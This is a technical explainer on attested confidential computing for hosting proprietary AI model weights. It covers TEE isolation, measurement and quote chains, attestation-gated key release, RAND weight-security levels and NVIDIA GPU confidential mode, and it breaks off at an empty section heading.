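# Attested confidential computing for hosting proprietary AI model components

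## What attested confidential computing is

Attested confidential computing is a method for running software on a machine that somebody else controls without letting them read the software's data. The processor seals off part of the computer so that the machine's own operating system and administrators cannot read the memory inside. The hardware then signs a statement of which software it loaded there, which a remote party can check before sending anything secret. This appeals to AI companies because a model can run in a rented data centre, or on a customer's own servers, without the people there getting a copy of it.

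### The gap that ordinary encryption leaves

A company can encrypt a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, when it stores them on a disk or sends them over a network. It normally has to decrypt them for inference, the computation that turns a user's input into the model's output, because inference consists largely of multiplying the input by the weights and a processor needs the actual numbers to do that. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concludes that inference requires full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights. An ordinary server therefore holds readable copies of all three in memory while the model runs. Both an administrator and the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer among several virtual machines, can copy them.

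Four parties have a stake in that memory. The model owner trained or adapted the model and wants its weights and architecture hidden from everybody else. The data owner sends the inputs and wants them and the outputs hidden from the model owner and the operator. The operator runs the machines, and may be a cloud company or a customer with servers on its own premises, in which case the operator is also the data owner. A cloud operator usually wants no access to the model owner's and data owner's secrets, so that it can assure them it has none. The hardware vendor, such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia, makes the chips and holds the keys that certify them. The other three parties have to trust the vendor, which must keep those keys secret from them.

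The model owner may have more to hide than weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for proving which model an online service ran, lists the number and width of the layers, the form of attention, the routing between sub-networks, the number formats and the hidden prompts. A company may also own only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises somebody else's base model, or an encoder, which converts text or images into the vectors that a larger model works on. Secret serving code is harder to accommodate because it handles the data owner's inputs, which gives the data owner good reason to inspect it. If the model owner keeps it secret, the other parties have to accept a program they have never seen. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume a loading program that all parties may read and that contains no secrets.

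### Why cryptography alone is not yet a substitute

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers, but it is still too slow for interactive use of even a small language model. Current systems also encrypt the prompt but leave the weights readable to the server. A zero-knowledge proof lets an outsider verify that a computation was correct without seeing its secret inputs. Producing the proof takes many times longer than the inference itself, and it does not hide the weights from the machine that produces it.

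Recent measurements show the size of the gap. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3 takes 94.5 seconds on one Nvidia H100 GPU, or 25.3 seconds on eight, just to process a prompt of 128 private tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 366.4 seconds on one H100 for the same model and prompt length, and its method does not aim to protect the server's weights. Encrypting the weights too is possible in principle, but multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one.

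According to Song, the most efficient full system takes about 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as an eight-GPU server takes to process the prompt. Proving times are falling. *Sable* (2026) reports 40 to 64 times less proving time per parameter and token than zkLLM, a 2024 system, although part of the gain comes from a faster GPU and Sable's proofs do not yet have the zero-knowledge property. Even with faster proofs, the operator could still read the weights, because the prover must hold the secret unencrypted (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026), and here the prover is the operator's machine.

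Secure multi-party computation hides both sides' secrets by letting several parties compute a result jointly without showing one another their inputs. It relies on the parties not colluding, and it is slow. Allen and colleagues report roughly five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, but put the overhead of confidential hardware below 7% for a model of about the same size. Companies accept having to trust a chip maker as well because of this difference in speed.

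### Isolation and memory encryption

Confidential hardware lets the processor compute on unencrypted data while restricting where that data can appear. It does this in an isolated region called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which comes in two main sizes. Intel's older design, SGX, protects a single process, called an enclave. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang et al., 2026) notes that the overhead of moving memory in and out limits an enclave's size. A confidential virtual machine protects a whole guest operating system and its applications, and it can have several terabytes of memory, enough for a large model. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP are the main examples. The larger region requires more trust because everything in the guest joins the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the protection to hold. A bug in any of them may let an attacker in. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves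 differ in that Amazon's own hypervisor supplies the attestation document, so the same company operates the machine and vouches for its isolation.

*Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes how TDX works, based on Intel's public documents and source code. A confidential virtual machine's data is readable only inside the processor package. When the data moves to main memory, the processor encrypts it with a key that is unique to that virtual machine and never leaves the encryption hardware. The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, but each memory page's address includes a key number, and only the TDX Module, Intel-signed software that runs in a special processor mode, may use the numbers reserved for confidential virtual machines. Any other software that reads a protected page gets zeros. If it writes to the page, the processor clears an ownership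 bit, and when the virtual machine next reads that page, the TDX Module can permanently shut the machine down. An optional mode adds a 28-bit authentication code to each line of memory, which also detects changes made directly in the memory chips.

AMD developed similar protection over three generations. SEV encrypted each virtual machine's memory, SEV-ES also encrypted its processor registers, and SEV-SNP added a table of page ownership that stops the hypervisor from corrupting, replaying or remapping memory.

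Confidential computing does not stop the operator from switching the machine off. Peripheral devices can reach only the memory that a virtual machine deliberately shares, and the version of TDX that Cheng and colleagues describe does not protect shared memory, which is why GPUs need confidential features of their own. Encryption hides the contents of memory but not which addresses a program reads. Lee and colleagues describe an attack on TDX, TDXRay, that exploits this in the tokenizer, the program that splits a prompt into tokens by looking up fragments in a table. An attacker who controls the host watches which table entries the tokenizer reads and reconstructs the prompt with over 90% similarity to the original, without decrypting anything. Lee and colleagues' own tokenizer, OTRO, hides the pattern of lookups and reveals only the prompt's length, with no added delay before the first word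 of the answer for prompts of the usual production length. The hardware does not provide this protection, so someone has to install a tokenizer that does.

### The measurement chain

Isolation gives little protection if the operator can put a different program in the TEE, such as one that copies the weights out. The hardware therefore records cryptographic hashes of software and configuration as it loads them, and each recorded hash is called a measurement. A cryptographic hash function H turns a file of any length into a short number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same number.

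Software loads in stages, and each stage measures the next before starting it. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference architecture for attestation, use the example of a computer whose read-only memory measures the bootloader, which then measures the operating system kernel. A single register can hold the record of the whole sequence, if each new measurement goes into it by the rule

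M_new = H(M_old || H(component))

where || means joining two strings end to end. Software can extend the register in this way but can never set it to a value of its choice.

A toy version with three components shows the effect. It replaces the outer hash with simple arithmetic. The register starts at zero, and each step multiplies the old value by 31, adds the component's hash, and keeps the last three digits. The approved bootloader, kernel and model server have the hashes 17, 42 and 58, and an attacker swaps in an altered kernel with the hash 43.

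| After loading | Approved software | Altered kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 17 | 17 |
| Kernel | 569 | 570 |
| Model server | 697 | 728 |

A checker who expects 697 and sees 728 knows that something in the sequence differs. Order also matters, so loading the approved model server before the approved kernel gives 177. The altered kernel cannot erase the record of itself, because the bootloader made that record before the kernel ran. With this toy arithmetic, the attacker could bring the final value back to 697 by also altering the model server so that its hash is 27. With a real hash function such as SHA-384, which TDX uses, nobody knows a practical way to compute a component that would cancel the change.

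TDX has five such registers of 48 bytes each. The launch register covers the virtual firmware. The TDX Module fills it while the hypervisor builds the virtual machine and locks it before the machine starts. The other four start at zero and are updated as the guest boots. By convention, they cover, in order, the firmware's configuration, the kernel with its start-up files and parameters, and the applications. Intel leaves the last register free. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) uses it to record an agent program's configuration and key, so that an operator cannot secretly substitute another agent.

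No earlier stage measures the first component in the chain, so the checker has to trust the manufacturer's claims about it. Birkholz and colleagues call such a component a root of trust.

### From measurements to a signed quote

The measurements are useful only if they reach the distant party unaltered. Birkholz and colleagues divide the work among three roles. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier judges that evidence against reference values, which are measurements chosen in advance as acceptable. The relying party acts on the verdict. One organisation can be both verifier and relying party, or the relying party can accept the verdict of a verifier it trusts. One of their standard cases is a manufacturer that wants to keep a machine-learning model secret from the customers who buy its device. The device attests, and the manufacturer's server then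 releases either the model or a key to decrypt it.

Cheng and colleagues set out the exchange for TDX, with a single remote party in both roles:

1. The remote party sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it has not used before.
2. Software inside the confidential virtual machine passes the nonce to the TDX Module and gets back a report with the current measurements. The processor authenticates the report with a secret key of its own, so only the same machine can check it.
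3. The Quoting Enclave, a small Intel program in an SGX enclave on that machine, checks the report and signs it with its attestation key. The signed report is the quote.
4. The remote party obtains the platform's certificate from Intel or from a local cache. It follows the signatures from the quote up to Intel, and checks that no key in the chain is on a revocation list and that the firmware is current.
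5. It confirms that its own nonce is in the quote and compares the measurements with the reference values.

If everything matches, the remote party can, for example, send the key that decrypts the weights. The nonce prevents an operator from replaying a quote that the machine produced before its software changed.

| Part of the quote | Contents in TDX | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | One launch register and four run-time registers | Identify the loaded software |
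| Version numbers | A security version number for each of Intel's trusted components | Expose outdated firmware with known flaws |
| Free field | 64 bytes that the software inside chooses | Carries the nonce, the hash of a public key, or a hash of both |
| Signature | The attestation key's signature and a certificate chain | Ties the quote to the hardware vendor |

A nonce alone cannot stop a dishonest operator from forwarding the challenge to a genuine TEE elsewhere, returning that machine's valid quote, and then receiving the secrets on an unprotected computer. To prevent this, the software in the TEE generates a fresh key pair and puts the hash of the public key in the free field before it requests the quote. The remote party encrypts its secrets to that public key. Only the TEE holds the private key, so an operator who returns another machine's quote cannot decrypt the secrets.

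### What a valid quote establishes

A valid TDX quote proves only that a key certified by Intel signed the hashes, version numbers and 64 bytes of data in the quote. Concluding that a genuine TEE loaded this software also requires trusting Intel's chips, firmware and key handling. Intel publishes the TDX Module's source code, but Cheng and colleagues observe that customers still have to trust that the version Intel signed is the one they reviewed. Allen and colleagues add that nothing in the protocol would stop a manufacturer working with a spy agency from issuing valid quotes for a fake TEE. The fake TEE could collect new secrets, though it would not necessarily give access to TEEs that were already running.

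Intel does not judge the software being attested. According to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), Intel's certification service lets customers verify that a quote came from a genuine Intel platform, but customers must check the quote's contents against their own security policy. A hash identifies a program but does not describe it, so even a program with a serious bug has a valid measurement. To learn what the program does, somebody has to read its source code and show that this source produces a binary with the same hash.

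The registers record software as it loads. If an attacker later sends an input that exploits a bug and takes over the running program, the program behaves differently but its measurements stay the same. TDX guards against interference from the host but leaves the virtual machine's owner to defend against this kind of takeover. The measurements also don't necessarily identify the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's loading program is generic, so unless it also records a hash of the weights, its measurement is the same whichever model it runs.

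An ordinary quote also contains no evidence of where the machine is or who has physical access to it. A server in a guarded data centre and an identical server in an attacker's workshop can produce equally valid quotes, but physical access makes further attacks possible. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes to address this by combining Intel's checks with evidence about the environment the platform runs in.

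## How Anthropic and Pattern Labs would release weight keys only to approved software

A quote protects a model only if access to something valuable depends on it. In the design that Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic published in June 2025, access to the key that decrypts the weights depends on the quote. The weights stay encrypted wherever the operator can reach them. A key management service (KMS), which stores encryption keys and controls their use, releases the key only to a TEE running software that the model owner has approved. The paper presents a reference design and lists its risks, but includes no implementation or measurements.

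The design has three parts. The inference service runs the model on the operator's machine. Model provisioning encrypts the finished weights so the model owner can keep them in ordinary cloud storage. The build environment turns source code into the image, the file that the hardware measures and runs in the TEE. All three need protection because an attacker who controls the build, for example, can put their own code next to the decrypted weights. The paper assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host machine, network and storage. It also assumes that each party regards the others as possible attackers.

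### A loader that contains no secrets

A program inside the TEE loads a model and runs it. Ordinary programs on the host start the TEE and carry its traffic. The TEE has no network connection of its own, only a predefined channel to the host, so the encrypted weights, the prompts and the messages to the KMS all pass through software that the operator controls.

The design rules out compiling the model's architecture or a decryption key into the program in the TEE, because the program's image is not encrypted. A TEE protects the memory of a running program, but the operator has the file that the program started from and can reverse-engineer it. The loader is therefore generic. After the hardware has measured it, it receives the architecture and weights as encrypted data.

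This also makes the loader easier to approve. All parties can read its code without learning anything about the model, and a well-designed loader can serve many models and may seldom need to change, so its reference values can stay the same for longer. However, the loader has to decrypt both the model owner's weights and the data owner's prompts, and the hardware does not stop it from sending either back out through the channel. The parties have to read the code to confirm that it uses them only for inference. Bugs matter as much as deliberate misuse, since a mistake in how the loader reads a weights file or a prompt could let an attacker run code inside the TEE.

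### How the key reaches the TEE

During provisioning, the model owner encrypts the weights with a data key. The owner then encrypts, or wraps, that data key with a second key, which stays in the KMS:

encrypted weights = Enc(data key, weights)

wrapped key = Enc(KMS key, data key)

This is called envelope encryption, and it means the KMS doesn't have to handle the weights. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up two terabytes, while a 256-bit data key is only 32 bytes. The model owner can store the encrypted weights and the wrapped key together, because neither is readable without the KMS.

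The release then goes as follows:

1. The host copies the encrypted weights and the wrapped key into the TEE.
2. The loader generates a fresh key pair and obtains a quote that includes the public key.
3. The loader opens an encrypted connection to the KMS through the host and sends the quote and the wrapped key.
4. The KMS checks the quote's signature and compares the measurements with its policy. If they match, it unwraps the data key.
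5. The KMS encrypts the data key to the public key in the quote and sends it back.
6. The loader recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights and loads the model.

The extra encryption in step 5 protects the reply even if the loader fails to check the KMS's certificate when it sets up the encrypted connection in step 3. The host carries the traffic, so such a loader could connect to an impostor who reads everything and passes it on. The impostor still could not use the reply, because only the TEE holds the private key.

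The protection depends on how carefully the KMS checks the quote. If the KMS validates the signature incorrectly, an attacker can substitute a malicious image and still receive the key. The KMS must also refuse to give the key to a TEE in debug mode, which lets the operator watch the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every decryption. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the KMS offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

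A similar exchange can protect prompts. The user's device itself checks the quote and encrypts the prompt with the TEE's public key. The paper treats this as a separate choice, so a service can hide the weights from the operator but still let the operator read the prompts.

### Where the key management service runs

Under this protocol, anyone who controls the KMS and has a copy of the encrypted weights can decrypt them. The paper considers three places to run the KMS.

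| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own KMS, in the model owner's account | Some already support policies based on quotes | Account administrators can edit the policy, and the cloud company controls the service |
| A machine belonging to the model owner | Cloud administrators cannot edit the policy | The owner must build a secure KMS that checks quotes correctly, and reach it over an external network |
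| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | The engineering is as hard, and some TEEs have no permanent storage for the key |

The cloud company's KMS is the most convenient option, and the paper uses an example from Amazon Web Services (AWS) to show its weakness. Suppose the model owner keeps the encrypted weights in an AWS storage bucket and the key in the AWS KMS, with a policy that allows decryption only by the approved TEE. An attacker then takes over the owner's AWS administrator account. The KMS would reject a decryption request from an ordinary server because it would have no valid quote. But the administrator account can edit the policy with an ordinary login, without attestation. The attacker adds a rule that lets their own account decrypt, then uses the KMS to decrypt the weights without the TEE or a quote.

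The cloud company could also bypass the policy because it runs the KMS, so a model owner who chooses this option still has to trust the company that the TEE was supposed to keep out.

According to the paper, moving the KMS to the model owner's machine eliminates the risk that an attacker will edit the policy. That holds for edits made through the cloud account, but someone who breaks into the owner's machine could presumably change the policy there.

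A KMS inside the TEE avoids both problems, because the key originates in protected memory and stays there. This is awkward in practice because a TEE without permanent storage can hold the key only in its encrypted memory, so it must keep running without interruption.

### Agreeing on what the loader does

Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose that the parties read the loader's source code to decide which hashes belong in the KMS policy. The model owner and the operator can own the code jointly and each audit it for anything malicious the other has added, but this leaves out the data owner. Publishing the code as open source lets the data owner check it too.

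The parties must also check that the compiled image matches the source code they have read. A model owner who compiled the loader alone could first add a few lines that copy out the prompts, and an operator who compiled it alone could add lines that copy out the weights. An attacker who broke into the build machine could add such lines without either party knowing.

A reproducible build solves this by producing exactly the same file for everyone who repeats it. One party publishes the image, and the others build their own copies only to compare them with the published one. Every stage has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to assembling it with its libraries into a container image and packaging that image for the TEE. If any stage writes even one timestamp into the file, the hash will change.

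If the parties cannot make the build reproducible, they can check the compiled program against the source with binary analysis tools such as BinDiff, though this takes more judgement than comparing two hashes. They can also use an image that an independent project has built and checked, if they can verify the project's assurances.

Reproducible builds do not catch a fault that all the builders share. If every party uses the same tampered compiler, they can all produce the same tampered image with matching hashes. The paper therefore asks the parties to vet their build tools too. It cites a 2016 security talk which showed that build utilities for Intel's SGX were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have inserted malware. It also recommends starting from an empty container image and adding only the libraries that the loader needs, since each extra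 library adds code to audit.

### Retired images and stolen weights

The model owner also has to withdraw approval from outdated software. Suppose version 1 of the loader has a bug that lets a malicious input take control of it. The model owner fixes the bug in version 2 and adds the new measurement to the KMS policy, but forgets to remove the old one. An attacker who controls a host can start version 1 and obtain a genuine quote for it. The KMS releases the data key, and the attacker uses the bug to run code inside the TEE, where the weights are readable. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

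The defence is to remove an image's measurement from the policy as soon as the owner retires the image. This does not help if an attacker has already extracted the data key, because the key still decrypts every copy of the weights encrypted with it. For a similar reason, the paper warns against protecting too many copies of a model with one KMS key.

The encrypted weights are also worth stealing without the key. A thief can store them until somebody compromises the KMS, finds a weakness in the cipher or builds a powerful enough quantum computer. Changing the policy later can't get that copy back. The owner therefore has good reason to restrict access to the encrypted files too, though how much this matters depends on how long the model stays valuable or dangerous.

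### What RAND asks of the TEE

The American research organisation RAND set out five security levels for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models with dangerous capabilities and are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states. Irregular says its paper with Anthropic explains in detail what RAND had described only briefly.

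At SL4, RAND recommends confidential computing when it is available and sets three conditions:

- The TEE protects against physical attacks. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not.
- The key that encrypts the weights originates inside the TEE and is stored only there.
- The TEE runs only signed code that auditors have approved in advance, and that code outputs nothing except the model's response.

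The condition on keys rules out both a KMS run by the cloud company and one on the model owner's machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept that this condition effectively requires a KMS inside the TEE, so their most convenient option is unsuitable for the most dangerous models. They add that the owner of such a model may want to hide the weights even from its own staff, starting when training begins. The owner could train inside a TEE, or train on hardened servers and destroy the unencrypted copy after provisioning.

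SL5 goes further and offers two storage options. One is a completely isolated network that lets out at most 50 gigabytes of data a month. The other is a new kind of hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device like those certificate authorities use to protect their signing keys. It would hold the weights as well as the keys, and its hardware would permit only inference and limited fine-tuning. RAND expected all production use at SL5 to rely on such devices but knew of none that existed.

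RAND asks for four independent layers of security at SL4 and eight at SL5, so neither level relies on the TEE alone. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. One SL4 measure is a hardware limit on how much data can leave the protected setup each year, for example 5% of the size of the weights, or 100 gigabytes for the two-terabyte model above. This limit slows down a thief even if the loader has a bug that leaks weights.

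In the preliminary draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn the highest level into requirements for AI chips. The chip must have its own key store that the host cannot access, and it must run only signed code, including the small programs that perform each mathematical operation. They note that signatures may not be enough, because a compromised host could combine individually approved operations in an order that leaks the weights. The chip's firmware could prevent this by enforcing an approved sequence, or the operations could be combined into larger programs that are verified as a whole. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether these remedies are feasible for real workloads.

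### Anthropic's own version

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a post that accompanied the paper, outlines how the company might apply the design to Claude. Most of the server software that runs the model stays outside the trust boundary, meaning it isn't allowed to handle secrets in readable form, so engineers can change it often without affecting security. A small loader in a separate virtual machine acts as a "virtual accelerator" for this software. It decrypts data for the real AI chip, runs the requested program there and returns encrypted results. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, a requirement meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed them.

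The loader's measurement in a quote can show that the loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic, but not which programs those are. This is enough for Anthropic to protect its own weights. Unless the quote also identified the signed programs, a customer would have to trust Anthropic's reviewers to ensure that nothing copies out their prompts. The post doesn't mention any check on the order in which the untrusted software runs the signed programs, which is the weakness that Thiergart and colleagues describe. It does set the goal that confidentiality should hold whatever the untrusted software does.

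This version also requires more trust in the cloud provider. Anthropic found that methods for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips were not yet well established. Until they were, it would rely on its cloud providers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor, so a compromised hypervisor could still threaten the weights. Anthropic was also exploring key servers run by outside parties, who would check the loader's code for themselves. Another idea was to have the loader run the model only with a signature from a safety classifier, a program that screens for harmful use.

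The post calls this an early sketch and does not say that Claude runs this way. More recently, LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic would bring in the technology and teams of Opaque, a confidential computing company, to secure the work of AI agents. Anthropic may have deployed more than it has announced. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some details, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections.

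Anthropic is also working on cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a response, which it describes in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). These proofs do not control who receives the weights, but a user could check them to learn which model answered. The measurement of a generic loader does not identify the model.

### Systems built since

Microsoft, Meta and Google are deploying confidential inference at production scale, according to Lee and colleagues. Smaller companies sell it too. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the Canadian AI company Cohere has added confidential computing to a service that gives each customer separate inference machines. It plans to publish the full serving software so that independent auditors can check that it does not log or leak customers' data. Auditors would still need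 to match the published code to the running image.

The company Confidential AI has a working system for releasing weight keys. It runs a modified version of Kubernetes, the widely used software for managing containers across many machines. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a problem that the 2025 paper does not discuss. The quote covers what the virtual machine contained at launch, but Kubernetes starts containers later, so different containers on the same machine have the same launch measurements. A KMS that checked only those measurements could give the key for one company's weights to another company's program. Confidential AI had to add an identity for each workload. Its system releases the key only if both the container image and its startup options match the policy, so the approved server with altered settings gets the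 encrypted weights but no key.

*OpenPcc* (June 2026) describes an open-source prototype for confidential inference on hardware anyone can buy. The prototype protects users' prompts and the model's answers. It was tested on Llama 3 8B, whose weights are public, and has no step for releasing a weight key. The results are still relevant to the Anthropic design because both systems rely on binding a public key to an attestation quote.

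The prototype runs the model in an Intel TDX virtual machine with one Nvidia H100 GPU. When the machine starts, it generates a key pair, then sends evidence from the processor and the GPU to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service. The service returns a signed token that covers both and contains a hash of the machine's public key and a nonce. A gateway stores the token and passes it to users' devices.

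The user's device checks the token's signature, compares the token's contents with a policy and recomputes the hash to confirm that the public key belongs to the attested machine. It then encrypts the prompt with a key that the gateway cannot derive, so the gateway can run outside a TEE. The design calls for the machine to erase the prompt and the model's intermediate data before sending the answer. Because the nonce comes from Intel's service and not from the user, the device relies on the token expiring after about five minutes to rule out old evidence.

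*OpenPcc* compares the system to the same server and gateway with the confidential features switched off, using 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Time to obtain a new token | 2.03 seconds |
| User's three checks | 1.53 milliseconds |
| Added delay before the first word of the answer, median | 6.73% |
| The same delay, worst case | 28.9% |
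| Loss of generation speed, median | 3.78% |

Obtaining the token is by far the slowest step, but many requests can share one. If N requests share a token, attestation adds about 2,032/N + 1.53 milliseconds to each, which is 21.9 milliseconds for 100 requests and 3.6 for 1,000. The largest percentage delay in the table is for a single request with a 32-token prompt, because the added time is fixed and the model processes such a short prompt quickly. With 64 simultaneous prompts of 1,024 tokens, the added delay is below 1%. These figures are for a small model on one GPU, and the prototype does not yet support models that need several.

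The prototype's security checks are less complete than the design suggests. The user's device accepts a machine whose firmware Intel has marked as out of date, so an attacker could exploit known flaws. The description of the implementation mentions checking only TDX's launch register, which does not cover the kernel or the applications. A device that checked nothing more could accept a machine whose serving program had been altered to log prompts.

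*OpenPcc* gives Anthropic's design no credit for reproducible builds, because Anthropic has published neither source code nor binaries. It gives its own design full credit, but the prototype has no public log of approved measurements and starts from a Debian Linux image that lacks a reproducible build. Tools exist to make each layer of the software reproducible, but according to *OpenPcc*, nobody has yet combined them at production scale into a build that gives independent parties the same final TDX measurement.

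## How NVIDIA's GPUs join the protected boundary, and what it costs

A confidential virtual machine protects memory attached to the CPU, but a large model does most of its arithmetic on GPUs. The weights must be copied to the GPU before the model can run, and prompts and answers pass between the CPU and GPU while it runs. If a model is too large for one GPU, the GPUs also exchange activations, the intermediate results that each layer passes to the next.

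On an ordinary server, this data crosses the PCIe link between the CPU and the GPU unencrypted, so the operator can copy it on the way. Researchers have reconstructed neural networks by recording such traffic. The host's administrators can also read the GPU's memory directly and change its settings. NVIDIA's confidential mode, introduced with its Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200), should prevent both kinds of access. Much of the firmware is secret, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues worked out how the mode operates on an H100 from open-source drivers, patents and intercepted messages (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2026).

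### From boot to inference

The operator turns on confidential mode with a setting stored on the GPU board, which takes effect at the next reset. The system then goes through these steps:

1. The GPU's boot processor checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before running it.
2. A firewall blocks the host from the protected region of GPU memory and from most of the control registers.
3. The GPU combines a secret that NVIDIA fused into the chip at manufacture with measurements of its firmware, and derives an attestation key from them. The chip's permanent identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
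4. The NVIDIA driver inside the confidential virtual machine and the GPU's firmware agree on a session secret that an eavesdropper on the link cannot work out. They derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic, 44 in all on an H100.
5. A verifier checks the GPU's signed attestation report.
6. The GPU starts accepting programs, and the driver sends it the encrypted weights and prompts.

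Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all 4.2 million positions in the H100's register space from the host. In ordinary mode, 7.94% returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 positions) in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not documented what those 1,042 positions do, and the researchers call on the company to explain why they remain readable.

The GPU still cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so data travels through a bounce buffer, a piece of shared memory that the host can see. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a white paper from the company (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes the transfer. The driver encrypts the data and places it in the buffer. The GPU copies it into protected memory, checks an authentication tag that exposes any change, and decrypts it. Both ends count the messages, so an old message that the host resends fails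 the check.

Confidential mode also disables features that engineers use to look inside a running GPU. It shuts off the JTAG debugging port, limits the server's remote management controller to basic health information, and turns off the performance counters, because patterns of activity can reveal information about the data. A developer mode turns the counters back on but leaves the encryption in place. The attestation report shows when this mode is active, so a key management service can refuse such a GPU just as it refuses a TEE in debug mode.

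Some information still leaks. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's firmware but leaves most of the accompanying metadata readable. A malicious host can see when commands are sent and could reorder, repeat or drop them by changing the queue pointers. How long a transfer takes may also reveal its size. None of this exposed weights or prompts in their experiments, but they could not inspect the part of NVIDIA's software that moves the weights, because it is closed source.

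Multiple GPUs also exchange traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between them. Hopper leaves this traffic unencrypted and treats the eight GPUs and the switches between them as one trusted group. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts it, so the switches no longer have to be trusted.

### Checking the CPU and the GPU together

The model owner now needs two pieces of evidence.

| | CPU quote | GPU report |
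|---|---|---|
| Signature leads back to | Intel or AMD | NVIDIA |
| Measurements cover | The virtual machine's software | The GPU's firmware and configuration |
| Usual source of reference values | The model owner | NVIDIA, for each driver and firmware release |

A verifier checks the GPU's report much as it checks a CPU quote, using a nonce, a certificate chain and a revocation check. The report contains up to 64 measurements, which the verifier compares with reference values downloaded from NVIDIA.

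The verifier can run inside the confidential virtual machine or elsewhere. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a remote service that checks the GPU's report and the CPU's measurements as one bundle. The virtual machine receives the key that decrypts the model only after both pass. The next section covers NVIDIA's architecture for customers' own machines, which builds on this exchange.

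A verifier needs both the CPU quote and the GPU report. A CPU quote might identify approved software that then sends the weights to a GPU with confidential mode switched off. A GPU report shows that a genuine GPU is running known firmware, but not what software controls it. That software matters because the virtual machine holds the decrypted weights before they go to the GPU, and its driver holds the session keys. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection. Forged CPU quotes, which a later section describes, can therefore defeat GPU attestation even when the GPU is sound.

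### Whether GPU memory is encrypted

In NVIDIA's main data-centre GPUs, confidential mode controls access to the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the processor, but does not encrypt its contents. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the weights stay encrypted in the GPU's memory, which is wrong for these GPUs.

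| GPU | Contents of GPU memory | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper H100 and H200 | Unencrypted, behind access controls | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | Unencrypted, behind access controls | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs |
| Blackwell RTX PRO 6000 | Encrypted on the way to external memory chips | None, since each virtual machine gets one GPU |
| Rubin | Protected, but NVIDIA's description does not specify encryption | Encrypted, for up to 72 GPUs |

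According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, data entering and leaving the GPU is encrypted on both Hopper and Blackwell, and the GPU decrypts incoming data in protected memory before processing it. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, also describe the HBM as unencrypted on the B300 and H200 systems they tested. The RTX PRO 6000 is an exception because its memory chips are outside the package, where an attacker could tap the wires. According to NVIDIA's release notes for that GPU, it encrypts this traffic.

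NVIDIA says its newest generation, Rubin, has a single security domain that covers 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs and protects GPU memory. StorageReview reports that every bus is encrypted, but bus encryption protects data only as it moves between chips. Neither statement establishes that Rubin encrypts the contents of its HBM.

An attacker who wants to read unencrypted HBM would have to open the chip package and probe inside it without destroying the chip. NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks like this from what confidential mode is meant to protect against. The owner of a very valuable model may not want to rule them out when an operator has the hardware for years.

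Google has begun to offer similar protection for its own AI chips, TPUs. According to *What's new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in November* (2026), a Google Cloud summary that IPv6.net republished, the new TPU 8tx system uses AMD host processors and supports confidential inference and fine-tuning.

### Where the time goes

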